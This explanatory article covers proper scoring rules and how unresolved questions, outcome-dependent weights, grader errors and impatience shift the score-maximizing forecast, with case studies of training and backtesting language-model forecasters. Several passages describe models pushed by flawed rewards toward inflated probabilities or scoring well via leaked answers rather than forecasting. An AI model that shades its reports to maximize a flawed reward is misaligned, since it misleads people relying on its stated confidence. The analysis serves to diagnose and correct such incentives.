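# Proper scoring rules when only some forecasts are scored or the grader makes mistakes

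## How proper scoring rules reward honesty, and what they assume

A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that a forecaster earns the best score, on average, by stating the probability it actually holds. Meteorologists devised the first such rules around 1950 to grade weather forecasts. Economists now use them to elicit people's beliefs, forecasting websites use them to rank members, and AI researchers use them to train language models. The mathematics assumes that every forecast is scored against the true outcome by a process the forecaster cannot affect. These assumptions often fail in practice. Many questions never resolve, meaning that nobody records an outcome for them. Graders make mistakes, and some forecasters can influence what the grader sees.

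A probability forecast attaches a number between 0 and 1 to each possible outcome of an uncertain event. For a yes/no question one number is enough, since 0.7 for rain tomorrow implies 0.3 for no rain. The forecaster may be a person, a trader or a language model. A scoring rule is a formula that takes the forecast and the outcome and returns a number, the score. Write p for the probability the forecaster really holds, q for the probability it reports, and S(q, y) for the score when the outcome is y, with y = 1 for yes and y = 0 for no. The expected score for reporting q is then

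p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if, for every p, no report gives a higher expected score than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. John McCarthy first stated the condition clearly in 1956, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

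Many natural-looking rules fail the test. Suppose a tournament pays each forecaster, in dollars, the probability they gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports q expects 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This rises with q, so the most profitable report is 1. Gneiting and Raftery class this linear score as improper despite its intuitive appeal. They also describe the zero-one score, which gives 1 if the outcome the forecaster rated more likely occurs and 0 otherwise. It is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects the same score of 0.7 from reporting 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99, and so has no reason to prefer the honest report.

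### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The best-known strictly proper rule came out of a practical complaint. Weather forecasters, wrote Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their grade than to analyze the weather, and so might forecast something other than what they expected. Brier's remedy was to grade probabilities by squared error. For a yes/no question the Brier score is

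(q − y)².

This is a loss, so lower is better. A fully confident forecast scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which gives exactly twice this figure and a range from 0 to 2.) The literature uses both penalties to minimize and rewards to maximize, and flipping the sign converts one into the other.

To see why honesty is best, take the average over the two outcomes. With probability p the event happens and the loss is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it does not and the loss is q². Multiplying out,

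p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term of the last expression depends on the report q. That term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The second term, p(1 − p), comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and equals 0.21 for a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7.

| Report | Brier loss if yes | Brier loss if no | Expected Brier loss at belief 0.7 | Expected logarithmic loss at belief 0.7 |
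|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.632 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

When the true probability is 0.70, reporting 0.90 gives an expected loss of 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the same figure as the benchmark for an unskilled predictor who answers 50% to every question. Small departures from the truth add little loss. Reporting 0.75 instead of 0.70 raises the expected loss by only 0.0025. If the forecaster also received a bonus of 0.1 times its reported probability, its best report would be 0.75, where the marginal loss, 2(q − p), equals 0.1. So a fairly slight distortion in the reward is enough to distort the forecast noticeably.

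Brier illustrated the score with ten real forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19 on the doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who couldn't tell the occasions apart would have done best by saying 0.3 every time, which would have scored 0.42. Saying 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. Halving these last two scores gives 0.21, the loss for the honest report, and 0.22, the loss for a report that is off by 0.1.

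The other standard rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln q if yes and ln(1 − q) if no. Its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The two rules differ most at the extremes. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives probability 0 to an event that then occurs scores minus infinity, so Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, have to allow infinite scores in their theory. Of two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one. Every strictly proper rule gives the true probabilities the best expected score, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different rules can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders,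 even with unlimited data.

Under any proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score (as a reward) forms a convex curve, one that bends upward like a bowl, when plotted against its real probability p. The expected score from always reporting a fixed q is a straight line that touches this curve at p = q. Because the curve is convex, the line never rises above it, so no report can beat the honest one in expectation. Gneiting and Raftery proved that, under some technical conditions, every convex curve yields a proper rule and every proper rule comes from such a curve. Strictly convex curves correspond to strictly proper rules.

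Proper scoring rules reward honesty on average, so a forecaster who says 0.7 and then sees the event fail was not necessarily dishonest or mistaken. Forecasters are calibrated when events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that such a forecast is calibrated only in aggregate, with roughly 30% of the events resolving negatively. Inspecting forecasts one at a time therefore cannot fix a badly designed reward.

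### What the proof assumes

The derivation above used four conditions without stating them.

| Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| Every forecast is certain to receive a score | Questions that never resolve, or that resolve more readily one way than the other |
| The weight on the score depends on neither the outcome nor the report | A scheme that counts one outcome more heavily, or checks some reports more often than others |
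| The recorded outcome is the true one | A grader who errs, or whom the forecaster can sway |
| The forecaster cares only about its expected score | Risk aversion, impatience, or a stake in how readers act on the forecast |

The first condition is stronger than the argument needs. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which report is best. If a fair coin decides whether a forecast gets a score, every report's expected score halves and honesty remains optimal. Honesty can stop being optimal when the chance of a score varies with the outcome or the report, but that violates the second condition. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) cites a 2011 result by Gneiting and Ranjan that multiplying a proper score by any weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper.

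Such weights can enter through routine calculations such as the skill score, which meteorologists often report. It rescales a forecaster's average score by that of a simple reference forecast, such as the historical frequency of rain, to make results comparable between places where the weather is easy to forecast and places where it is hard. The reference forecast's score depends on the actual weather, so the divisor changes with the outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier version, Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, so the flaw matters most in small samples.

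The third condition fails when the scorer can't observe the outcome directly. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) gives the example of asking whether a person is happy, where the scorer has at best a related observation. The condition also fails when the grader gets the outcome wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that language models used as judges sometimes mark long incorrect answers as correct, even in mathematics.

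The derivation also holds p fixed while q varies, which is reasonable for rain but much less so for a bank run. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank, and whose readers see it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run therefore depends on the report. The paper shows that the report with the best expected score generally does not match what the forecaster believes after making it. The incentive fails because the forecaster influences the event, even though every forecast is scored and the grader makes no mistakes.

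### How a language model becomes a forecaster

Language models are first trained with a proper scoring rule. In pretraining, a model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text, and the usual loss is the negative of the logarithmic score, as Oesterheld and colleagues note. The conditions in the table are easy to meet in pretraining because the text provides every answer immediately.

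Training a model to forecast events or state its confidence in an answer usually involves a further stage of reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a program or another model grades it, and the training procedure makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. Over many questions, this raises the model's expected score. The model may answer a question and state its confidence, and a checker then compares the answer with a reference. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains models this way, with a reward that combines correctness with confidence. The model may instead state the probability of a future event and be graded once the outcome is known. In *FutureWorld* (2026), an environment for training on live questions, the reward is the negative Brier loss, and a model that fails to produce a valid probability receives −1, the lowest possible reward.

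The most common reward for training models to reason is still based only on whether the answer is right or wrong. It gives a model no credit for accurately stating how unsure it is. It also favors guessing, because even a wild guess might earn a point, while admitting ignorance never does.

A recent system shows how the pieces fit together. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained an openly available model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model revisited each event on several dates before it resolved, searched a news archive cut off at that date, and reported a probability for every possible outcome. Each report then earned a negative Brier score against the eventual result. On later events that the model had not trained on, its average Brier loss fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (Many of these questions have more than two possible answers and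 the loss sums over all of them, so the 0.25 benchmark does not apply; spreading the probability evenly scored 0.771.)

Ye and colleagues split a forecaster's shortfall into two parts. The information gap is the loss from not finding the relevant evidence, and the reporting gap is the loss from stating a probability other than the one the evidence in hand supports. Properness guarantees that the reporting gap is smallest when the report matches the evidence. A forecaster who is honest in this sense can still be badly informed, and a falling score alone is not enough to tell which gap has narrowed.

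They also found the weighting problem inside the training procedure. Their method, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt the same question several times and reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average reward. The standard version also divides by the spread of rewards within the group. That spread depends on which outcome occurred, so the division weights the outcomes unequally. Suppose the evidence supports 0.7 on a yes/no question and the model's reports cluster tightly around 0.7. Brier losses then vary more if the answer is no, so the division shrinks the updates from "no" more than those from "yes". By their formula, training in the large-group limit favors a report of about 0.84, and this target rises further as the reports move toward it. Subtracting the average without dividing by the spread preserves the incentive to report honestly. In their experiments,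 the division worsened the probability scores but barely changed how often the model's top choice was right, so someone who tracked only accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

None of this requires a model to intend anything, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever internal patterns produced the rewarded behavior. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivations" to predict an AI's outputs, without claiming that the AI contains anything like a motive or a belief. Oesterheld and colleagues explicitly assume that one can ascribe beliefs to a model. For a trained model, then, the "real probability" can mean the one that its available information supports. If a flawed reward is highest for a report of 0.84 when the evidence supports 0.7, a human tournament player might work that out and raise the forecast on purpose. A language model can arrive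 at the same number because training reinforced the attempts that happened to come out high. In both cases, the score-maximizing report shows which way the reward pushes the forecast, though how far a particular model moves also depends on how long it trains and how it behaved at the start.

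## Scoring only the questions that happen to resolve

Suppose a forecasting site asks a thousand questions, has answers to six hundred a year later, and scores only those. Whether its members had a reason to report their real probabilities depends on why the other four hundred answers are missing. If the staff looked up answers in random order and ran out of time, members still had that reason. But if yes answers are more likely to make the news and so get scored, members can expect better scores by reporting a higher probability of yes than they believe, and the best adjustment is easy to calculate.

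### How unequal weights move the best report

Let the scorer multiply a strictly proper score by w1 when the outcome is yes and by w0 when it is no, with both weights above zero. A forecaster who believes p and reports q then expects

p · w1 · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · w0 · S(q, 0).

Now divide by p · w1 + (1 − p) · w0. The divisor does not contain q, so dividing by it leaves the best report where it was. The two coefficients now add up to 1, which makes the expression the ordinary, unweighted expected score of someone whose real probability is

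p · w1 / (p · w1 + (1 − p) · w0).

Under a strictly proper rule, that person's only best report is this number, so it is also the only best report for the forecaster who believes p and faces the weights. The argument does not depend on the form of S, so the result is the same for the Brier score, the logarithmic score and every other strictly proper rule.

The formula is easier to read in odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. The best report has odds of (w1/w0) · p/(1 − p), which are the honest odds times w1/w0. The weights therefore add the constant ln(w1/w0) to the log-odds of every forecast. Doubling the weight on yes adds 0.69, whatever the forecaster believes.

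| Real probability | Best report if yes counts half as much as no | Best report if yes counts twice as much | Best report if yes counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Because the shift is constant, anyone who knows the ratio of the weights can reverse it. A report of q corresponds to a real probability of q · w0 / (q · w0 + (1 − q) · w1). This formula accounts for the report of 0.84 that Ye and colleagues derived for AlphaBet, where yes had about 7/3 times the weight of no.

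Dennis Lindley published the underlying lemma in 1982. It uses the fact that at the best report, a small change in q gains as much in one outcome as it loses in the other, once each is multiplied by its probability. For the weighted Brier loss, the condition is p · w1 · 2(1 − q) = (1 − p) · w0 · 2q, and solving for q gives the formula above. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) applies the lemma to forecasters who value early payoffs more than late ones, which can also give outcomes unequal weights. *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) gives the general result for quantities such as rainfall or inflation, where the forecast is a whole probability curve. If the scorer multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best curve to report is the true one multiplied by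 that weight and rescaled to a total probability of 1.

### Why the question failed to resolve

A forecast usually earns no score if its question never resolves. The weight w1 is then the probability that a question resolves when the true answer is yes, and w0 is the probability that it resolves when the true answer is no. With these weights, the formula becomes Bayes' rule, so the best report is the probability of yes given that the question resolves.

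When the two chances are equal, that probability is p. The chances must be equal given what the forecaster knows, but the share of questions that resolve can still vary widely. For example, a site might resolve every question about sports but only one in ten about politics. Members can see the topic, and within each topic a yes is as likely to resolve as a no, so honest forecasts still have the best expected score on both. The site's average scores will mostly reflect skill at sports, which affects how to interpret them but not the incentive to be honest.

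Scoring only resolved questions can reward misreporting when the outcome affects whether a question resolves. Suppose the question is whether a company will suffer a data breach this year. A breach often becomes public, but the absence of one is hard to confirm. If the question resolves 80% of the time when there is a breach and 40% of the time when there isn't, a forecaster who thinks the chances are even should report 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 0.667, to maximize their expected score.

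Some questions go unresolved by design. A site may ask, "If the committee votes in March, will it approve the drug?" and void the question if there is no vote. Bruno de Finetti analyzed such arrangements as called-off bets, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane describe his two versions in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. In the betting version, the forecaster names a fair price for a contract that pays if A happens and is called off if condition B fails. An opponent then chooses whether to buy or sell and how much, and de Finetti worried that the forecaster would shade the price in anticipation. The scoring version has no opponent. The forecaster's loss is the squared error if B occurs and zero otherwise. The expected loss is the probability of B times the expected loss given B, so the best report is the probability of A given B.

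The arithmetic is the same for the drug and the data breach, and both questions produce a conditional probability. That is what the person asking about the drug wanted, but the person asking about the breach wanted a plain probability. A reader can also mistake the conditional forecast from a question that may be voided for a plain probability. If the forecast for approval is 0.6 and the chance of a vote is 0.5, the chance that the committee votes in March and approves the drug is only 0.3.

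Called-off scoring also weakens the incentive to forecast accurately when the condition is unlikely. Misstating a probability by 0.1 raises the expected Brier loss by 0.01 if the question is certain to count, but by only 0.0005 if it has a 5% chance of counting. Honesty is still strictly best, though a forecaster has little reason to work hard on the answer.

### Why resolved cases alone cannot recover the belief

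A scorer who knows w1/w0 can reverse the shift. An example with two forecasters shows that no payment rule can remove the need to know this ratio.

| | Belief A | Belief B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Yes, and the question resolves | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| No, and the question resolves | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Yes, but the question never resolves | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No, but the question never resolves | 0.3 | 0.1 |
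| Best report under any strictly proper rule applied to resolved cases | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Suppose forecaster A thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening, and that the question about it has an 80% chance of resolving if the event happens and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Forecaster B puts these three chances at 70%, about 57% and about 67%. Although they disagree about both the event and how the site works, they both expect a 40% chance of a resolved yes, a 20% chance of a resolved no, and a 40% chance of no resolution.

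A payment can depend only on the report and on what the scorer sees, which is yes, no or nothing. For any report q, both forecasters therefore expect the same payment, which is 0.4 times the payment after yes, plus 0.2 times the payment after no, plus 0.4 times the payment after nothing. This means the same report is best for both. If a scheme makes 0.5 the only best report for A, B also does best by reporting 0.5, even though that is not B's actual probability. A flat fee avoids this problem by making every report equally good, but it gives neither forecaster a reason to be honest.

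Asking more detailed questions doesn't help either. The scorer could use a three-outcome scoring rule to elicit the chances of a resolved yes, a resolved no and no resolution, but both forecasters would honestly answer 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. They differ only in how they divide the 0.4 for no resolution between yes and no, and no observation can test that division.

Those three numbers do limit the belief to a range. The probability of yes is 0.4 if every unresolved question would have been a no, and 0.8 if every one would have been a yes. The width of the range always equals the probability that a question goes unresolved. If only 2% of questions go unresolved, a report of 0.5 can stand for anything from 0.49 to 0.51, and the reason they went unresolved hardly matters. The same 2% is serious for rare events, because a report of 0.01 could reflect a real probability of nearly 0.03, about three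 times as high.

To do better, the scorer needs information from outside the resolved cases. An audit might establish how often each kind of outcome resolves, or staff could pick some unresolved questions at random and investigate them until they have an answer.

### Forecasts judged only after disasters

Selection is most extreme when forecasts are scored only if the event happens. Then w0 is zero, and the best report is 1 for anyone who thinks the event is possible. No correction can recover their beliefs from their reports, because they all report the same number.

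Sebastian Lerch and colleagues named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Public discussion of forecasts tends to begin after a catastrophe. Economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis became known for superior foresight. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors put six scientists and a government official on trial for failing to warn the public. A court convicted all seven of involuntary manslaughter in 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, by then reduced to two years.

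Weights less extreme than one and zero can also do harm. If past forecasts get a hundred times as much scrutiny after a disaster as after an ordinary day, a forecaster who thinks the risk is 1% looks best on average by announcing about 50%.

A simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* shows how thoroughly this can reverse a ranking. It draws 10,000 values of a quantity whose variance is one-third predictable. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and states the correct distribution. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution and states it every time. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. One of the scores is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier loss for the question "Will the value be at most z?" over every possible threshold z.

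| Forecaster | Ranked probability score, all cases | Ranked probability score, top 5% of outcomes | Logarithmic loss, all cases | Logarithmic loss, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

Lower scores are better. The extremist is by far the worst of the three on all cases but the best on the top 5% of outcomes. This reversal depends on how predictable the quantity is. When the perfect forecaster can foresee most of the variation, it also scores best on the extreme cases. When little is predictable, even an excellent forecast will have put most of its probability on less extreme outcomes. Earthquakes and financial crises are hard to predict, so they are among the events for which judging forecasts in hindsight is least reliable.

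People who care mostly about extremes can soundly put the weight on thresholds instead of outcomes. A flood agency can score only the question "Will the river pass five meters?" and ignore how well anyone forecasts ordinary levels. It scores that question every day, including the many days when the river stays low, so a false alarm worsens the forecaster's score. The threshold-weighted ranked probability score does this for all thresholds above a chosen level. With the level set at the top 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster in the simulation scores 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

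When the outcome falls outside the region of interest, the censored likelihood score grades the probability that the forecast gave to falling outside. According to *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules*, such censoring yields scores that remain strictly proper for the region. The conditional likelihood score instead rescales the forecast to the region and ignores outcomes outside it. It is proper, and it works like a bet that is called off if the outcome falls outside the region. If the region covers disasters, the score rewards an honest forecast of how bad a disaster would be, but gives no incentive to be honest about how likely one is.

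Researchers disagree about how much the weighted versions add. In the simulations in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, statistical tests based on the plain logarithmic score were generally at least as good at identifying the better forecast, even when the focus was on extremes. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that the weighted scores are useful when someone cares about only one region, since a forecast can be good there and poor elsewhere. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy for single-number forecasts. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later supplied one, which compares forecasting systems over the same set of events instead of selecting the extremes afterwards.

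### Events that have not happened by the cutoff

Selection almost automatically affects forecasts of when something will happen, because observation has to stop at some point. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) describes a flood forecasting system that predicts a river's height for each of the next 168 hours. The event occurs in the first hour that the river passes the major flood level. In many runs the river doesn't pass that level within those 168 hours, so observers can record only that the flood, if there is one, comes after hour 168.

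Scoring only the runs that have a flood time rewards forecasters for claiming that a flood is certain. Suppose a forecaster gives a one-third chance to a flood in the first half of the week, one third to a flood in the second half and one third to no flood that week. If runs without a flood are left out, the forecaster expects the best score by reporting one half, one half and zero.

The fix is to treat "not by hour 168" as an outcome. For each hour up to the cutoff, the forecast implies a probability that the flood has already begun, and the records show whether it had. Adding up the Brier losses over those hours gives a threshold-weighted score that needs no information from after the cutoff. In a run without a flood, the outcome is "no" at all 168 hours. The score is proper for the part of the forecast that covers the week, but it doesn't evaluate the rest.

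Taggart and Loveday's team at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology proved that forecasts of a quantile, such as the median, can still be scored properly despite the cutoff, but forecasts of the mean cannot. For example, a manufacturer might track machines under warranty for 12 months and see 60% of them fail at month 6. The rest could all fail at month 18 or all fail at month 60, and the records would be the same. The median failure time is 6 months in both cases, but the mean is 10.8 months in the first and 27.6 in the second, so no score based on the records could reward the correct mean in both.

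Taggart and colleagues assume a cutoff fixed in advance and the same for every case. Medical studies often lose track of patients at irregular times, and very sick patients may be more likely to drop out. That brings back the problem of beliefs A and B, because whether a record is missing can depend on what it would have contained.

### Language models tested on questions that already have answers

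Testing a forecaster on open questions can take months or years, so developers of language models often use a backtest instead. They give a model only the information available at some past date, ask it about events that followed, and grade it immediately. They can only grade questions with known answers, so whether a question is included depends on its outcome.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found a clear case in a widely used dataset that Danny Halawi and colleagues had assembled from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One question was "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" It could not resolve no before 2036, so it could be in the dataset only if the answer was yes. That makes w0 zero and the best report 1. A model that gave a sensible estimate of 0.2 would have a Brier loss of 0.64, while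 one that inferred the answer from the date of the test would have a loss of zero. The bias can also run toward no. A question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 could not resolve yes until 2026, so in a 2025 backtest its answer can only be no.

At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's dataset had resolved early in this way, so answering them took no forecasting. In another dataset, from 2025, the figure was at least 10%. Even small shares matter because the differences between forecasters are also small. If a model that otherwise averages a Brier loss of 0.20 scores perfectly on the 3.8% of questions that had already resolved, its average drops by almost 0.008. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of 0.012 between its best model and OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model. Paleka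 and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from the score how much models benefited from this shortcut. They do not claim to have shown that models exploited it, and they note that a ranking could stay the same if all models benefit equally.

They recommend keeping a question only if the tester could by now have confirmed every possible answer. Hoga and Lehmann apply the same rule to forecasts from Metaculus, using only questions that had to resolve by August 2024, when they collected the data. Without the rule, they write, the sample would have a "surprisingly early bias." The rule discards a lot of data because it excludes every question with a distant deadline, and the window for backtesting is already narrow because developers now release models soon after their training data ends. A tester can avoid some of this loss by moving the deadline up to the date of data collection, as Taggart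 and colleagues do with floods, and asking, for example, whether Sudan will have a civil war before February 2024. This works only if the dataset also includes the countries where no war broke out.

In training, the same selection distorts the grade and also changes what the model learns to say. Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved yes/no questions from Polymarket. For each question they drew a random forecast date between its opening and its scheduled close, supplied news headlines from before that date, and rewarded the model with the negative Brier loss. They then tested it on 1,265 later questions. Because the fact that a question has resolved can reveal information about the future, they restricted the test set to questions originally scheduled to close by the time they built it. They also dropped questions that had attracted no trading and questions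 whose headlines another model, o3, flagged as containing later information.

They describe these precautions for the test set only. If the training questions included many that resolved before their deadlines, the reward would have favored inflated forecasts on questions of the form "Will X happen before Y?" Suppose that 90% of the training questions of this form were fairly selected and came true 20% of the time, and the other 10% were included only because the event had already happened. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart gets the highest expected reward by reporting 0.28 instead of 0.20. Inflated forecasts would score worse on the filtered test set, so they could not explain the model's good results. They might explain a little of the remaining gap between the best trained model, which had a Brier loss of 0.190, and Polymarket's own prices, which had a loss of 0.151, but the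 published results don't separate this effect from ordinary lack of skill.

### What the usual filters leave behind

A filter is harmless if someone could have applied it on the forecast date using only what the forecaster could see. For example, it is harmless to drop questions about celebrities, or questions that had already resolved by the forecast date if the forecaster knew which ones had. Filters that use later events can be biased even if they are meant to improve the data.

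Requiring a minimum trading volume may favor questions that resolve yes, because trades keep arriving after the forecast date and may arrive faster when an event starts to look likely. Requiring a minimum number of forecasters can have the opposite effect. Paleka and colleagues found that over half of the questions that resolved each month on the prediction site Manifold had fewer than 12 forecasters, and that a filter on this number removes many short-lived questions. If questions close quickly mainly because the event has happened, the filter removes questions that resolved yes. Screening out questions with leaked headlines could also remove them, since an event that occurs generates more news than one that does not. The size of these effects is unclear, and they may partly cancel.

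A larger problem arises when the outcome affects whether anyone writes the question. To get more data, some researchers have language models turn news articles into questions that someone could have asked earlier. In one dataset built this way, Paleka and colleagues found a question that nobody would have asked in October 2024, about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November. In the formula, w1 is now the chance that the question gets written if the event happens, and w0 the chance if it doesn't. If w1 is a thousand times w0, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.5 for an event whose real probability is one in a thousand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are overly specific in this way, though they call the estimate subjective.

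To measure how well a model could do without forecasting, they also trained a small language model from 2021, with no access to news, to guess the answers from the wording alone. It was right on more than 80% of the yes/no questions in that dataset, after they had balanced the answers so that always saying yes would score 50%. On questions written by people, it was right 55% of the time for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold. Some researchers add altered copies of each question with the opposite answer. This balances the yeses and noes, but the questions are still ones that nobody would have asked in advance. News-based questions also miss outcomes that end news coverage of a subject. After a company shuts down early in the year, few articles will prompt a question about its third-quarter revenue, even though a forecaster could reasonably have faced that question the year before.

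Deliberate balancing, in contrast, is easy to correct. Suppose a developer has 300 questions that resolved yes and 700 that resolved no, and discards 400 of the noes at random to make the classes equal. Each yes then has weight 1 and each no has weight 3/7, so a model trained on the balanced set will tend to report 0.5 where the evidence supports 0.3. Because the developer knows the weights, they can multiply the model's reported odds by 3/7 to recover the original scale.

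Even a well-filtered dataset usually lacks a few questions that passed their deadline without a clear answer, perhaps because of a dispute or because nobody checked. Paleka and colleagues regard forecasting open questions and waiting for the results as the gold standard. This removes the temptation to choose questions by their answers, but some questions may still never resolve. A developer who fixes the list in advance can at least count them. If 30 of 1,000 questions never resolve, the true share of yeses is uncertain by 3 percentage points, and a claimed improvement in calibration smaller than that could come entirely from the missing answers.

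## Long waits, early resolution and impatient forecasters

Even when every question eventually resolves, a yes may come at a different time from a no. "Will X happen by 2030?" can resolve yes on any day before the deadline, but it can't resolve no until the deadline has passed. A forecaster who values points next month more than points in 2030 therefore gives extra weight to the score for yes. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a forecaster in the top 1% on the site CSET-Foretell, who was commenting on whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The forecaster wrote that a yes would bring a lot of points, but a no was years away, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then."

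### How impatience changes the best report

People discount a future reward when they value it less the longer they have to wait. Discounting doesn't weaken the incentive to be honest if yes and no are scored on the same date, because it shrinks both scores by the same factor. If yes can be scored sooner, the discount acts as a weight that depends on the outcome. In the formula from the previous section, w1 is then the present value of a point for yes, averaged over the dates when the event might happen, and w0 is the present value of a point at the deadline. This holds whether a site awards points or deducts them, because an impatient forecaster also minds an early penalty more than a late one.

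Hoga and Lehmann illustrate this with a best-of-three series between Alice and Bob. Alice has won the first match, and the forecaster must state the probability that she wins the series. If the players are evenly matched, Alice wins the series in the second match with probability 0.5 and in the third with probability 0.25, for a total of 0.75. Bob can win the series only in the third match. Suppose the forecaster values a payment after the second match 20% more than the same payment after the third. Two-thirds of Alice's chance of winning comes from the second match, so the average weight on yes is 2/3 × 1.2 + 1/3 × 1, or about 1.133, while the weight on no is 1. The honest odds of 3 to 1 become 3.4 to 1, and the forecaster's best report is 3.4/4.4, or about 0.773.

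The bias reverses if the question is whether Bob will win, because that question can resolve no after the second match but can't resolve yes until after the third. The best report then falls from 0.25 to 0.227. "Will Germany win the 2018 World Cup?" has the same structure, because a team can go out in the first round but can't win before the final. Other questions can resolve early either way. For example, a candidate to succeed a company's CEO may get the job, die or lose out to someone else at any time. The direction of the bias then depends on which answer the forecaster expects sooner.

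The distortion grows as the wait gets longer and the discount rate gets higher. The table below assumes that the deadline is five years away and that the event, if it happens, is equally likely to happen at any point before then. The yearly discount rates compound continuously.

| Real probability | Best report at a 5% discount rate | Best report at 10% | Best report at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
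| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Hoga and Lehmann also prove a theorem about forecasts of when an event will happen. The site scores these with the continuous ranked probability score and pays as soon as the event occurs. Let T be the time of the event, or the deadline if the event hasn't happened by then, and let F(t) be the forecaster's real probability that T is no later than t. With discount rate r, the only best report is

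G(t) = F(t) · E[e^(−rT) | T ≤ t] / E[e^(−rT)],

where E stands for an average over the forecaster's beliefs about T. In other words, the best report multiplies the probability of each date by the present value of a payment on that date, then rescales the total to 1. Because G(t) is never below F(t), an impatient forecaster does best by claiming that the event will come sooner, and also that it is more likely to come before the deadline at all. Suppose the forecaster is sure that an event will happen within ten years and thinks every date equally likely. At a 10% discount rate, the best report gives a 62% chance that it happens in the first five years instead of 50%. As the discount rate grows without limit, the best report puts all the probability on the earliest possible date.

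The result holds for any discounting in which a later payment is never worth more than an earlier one. For smooth probability curves, it agrees with Gneiting and Ranjan's rule for weighted scores. The new theorem also covers the lump of probability at the deadline, which represents the chance that the event happens later or never.

### What forecasters on Metaculus did

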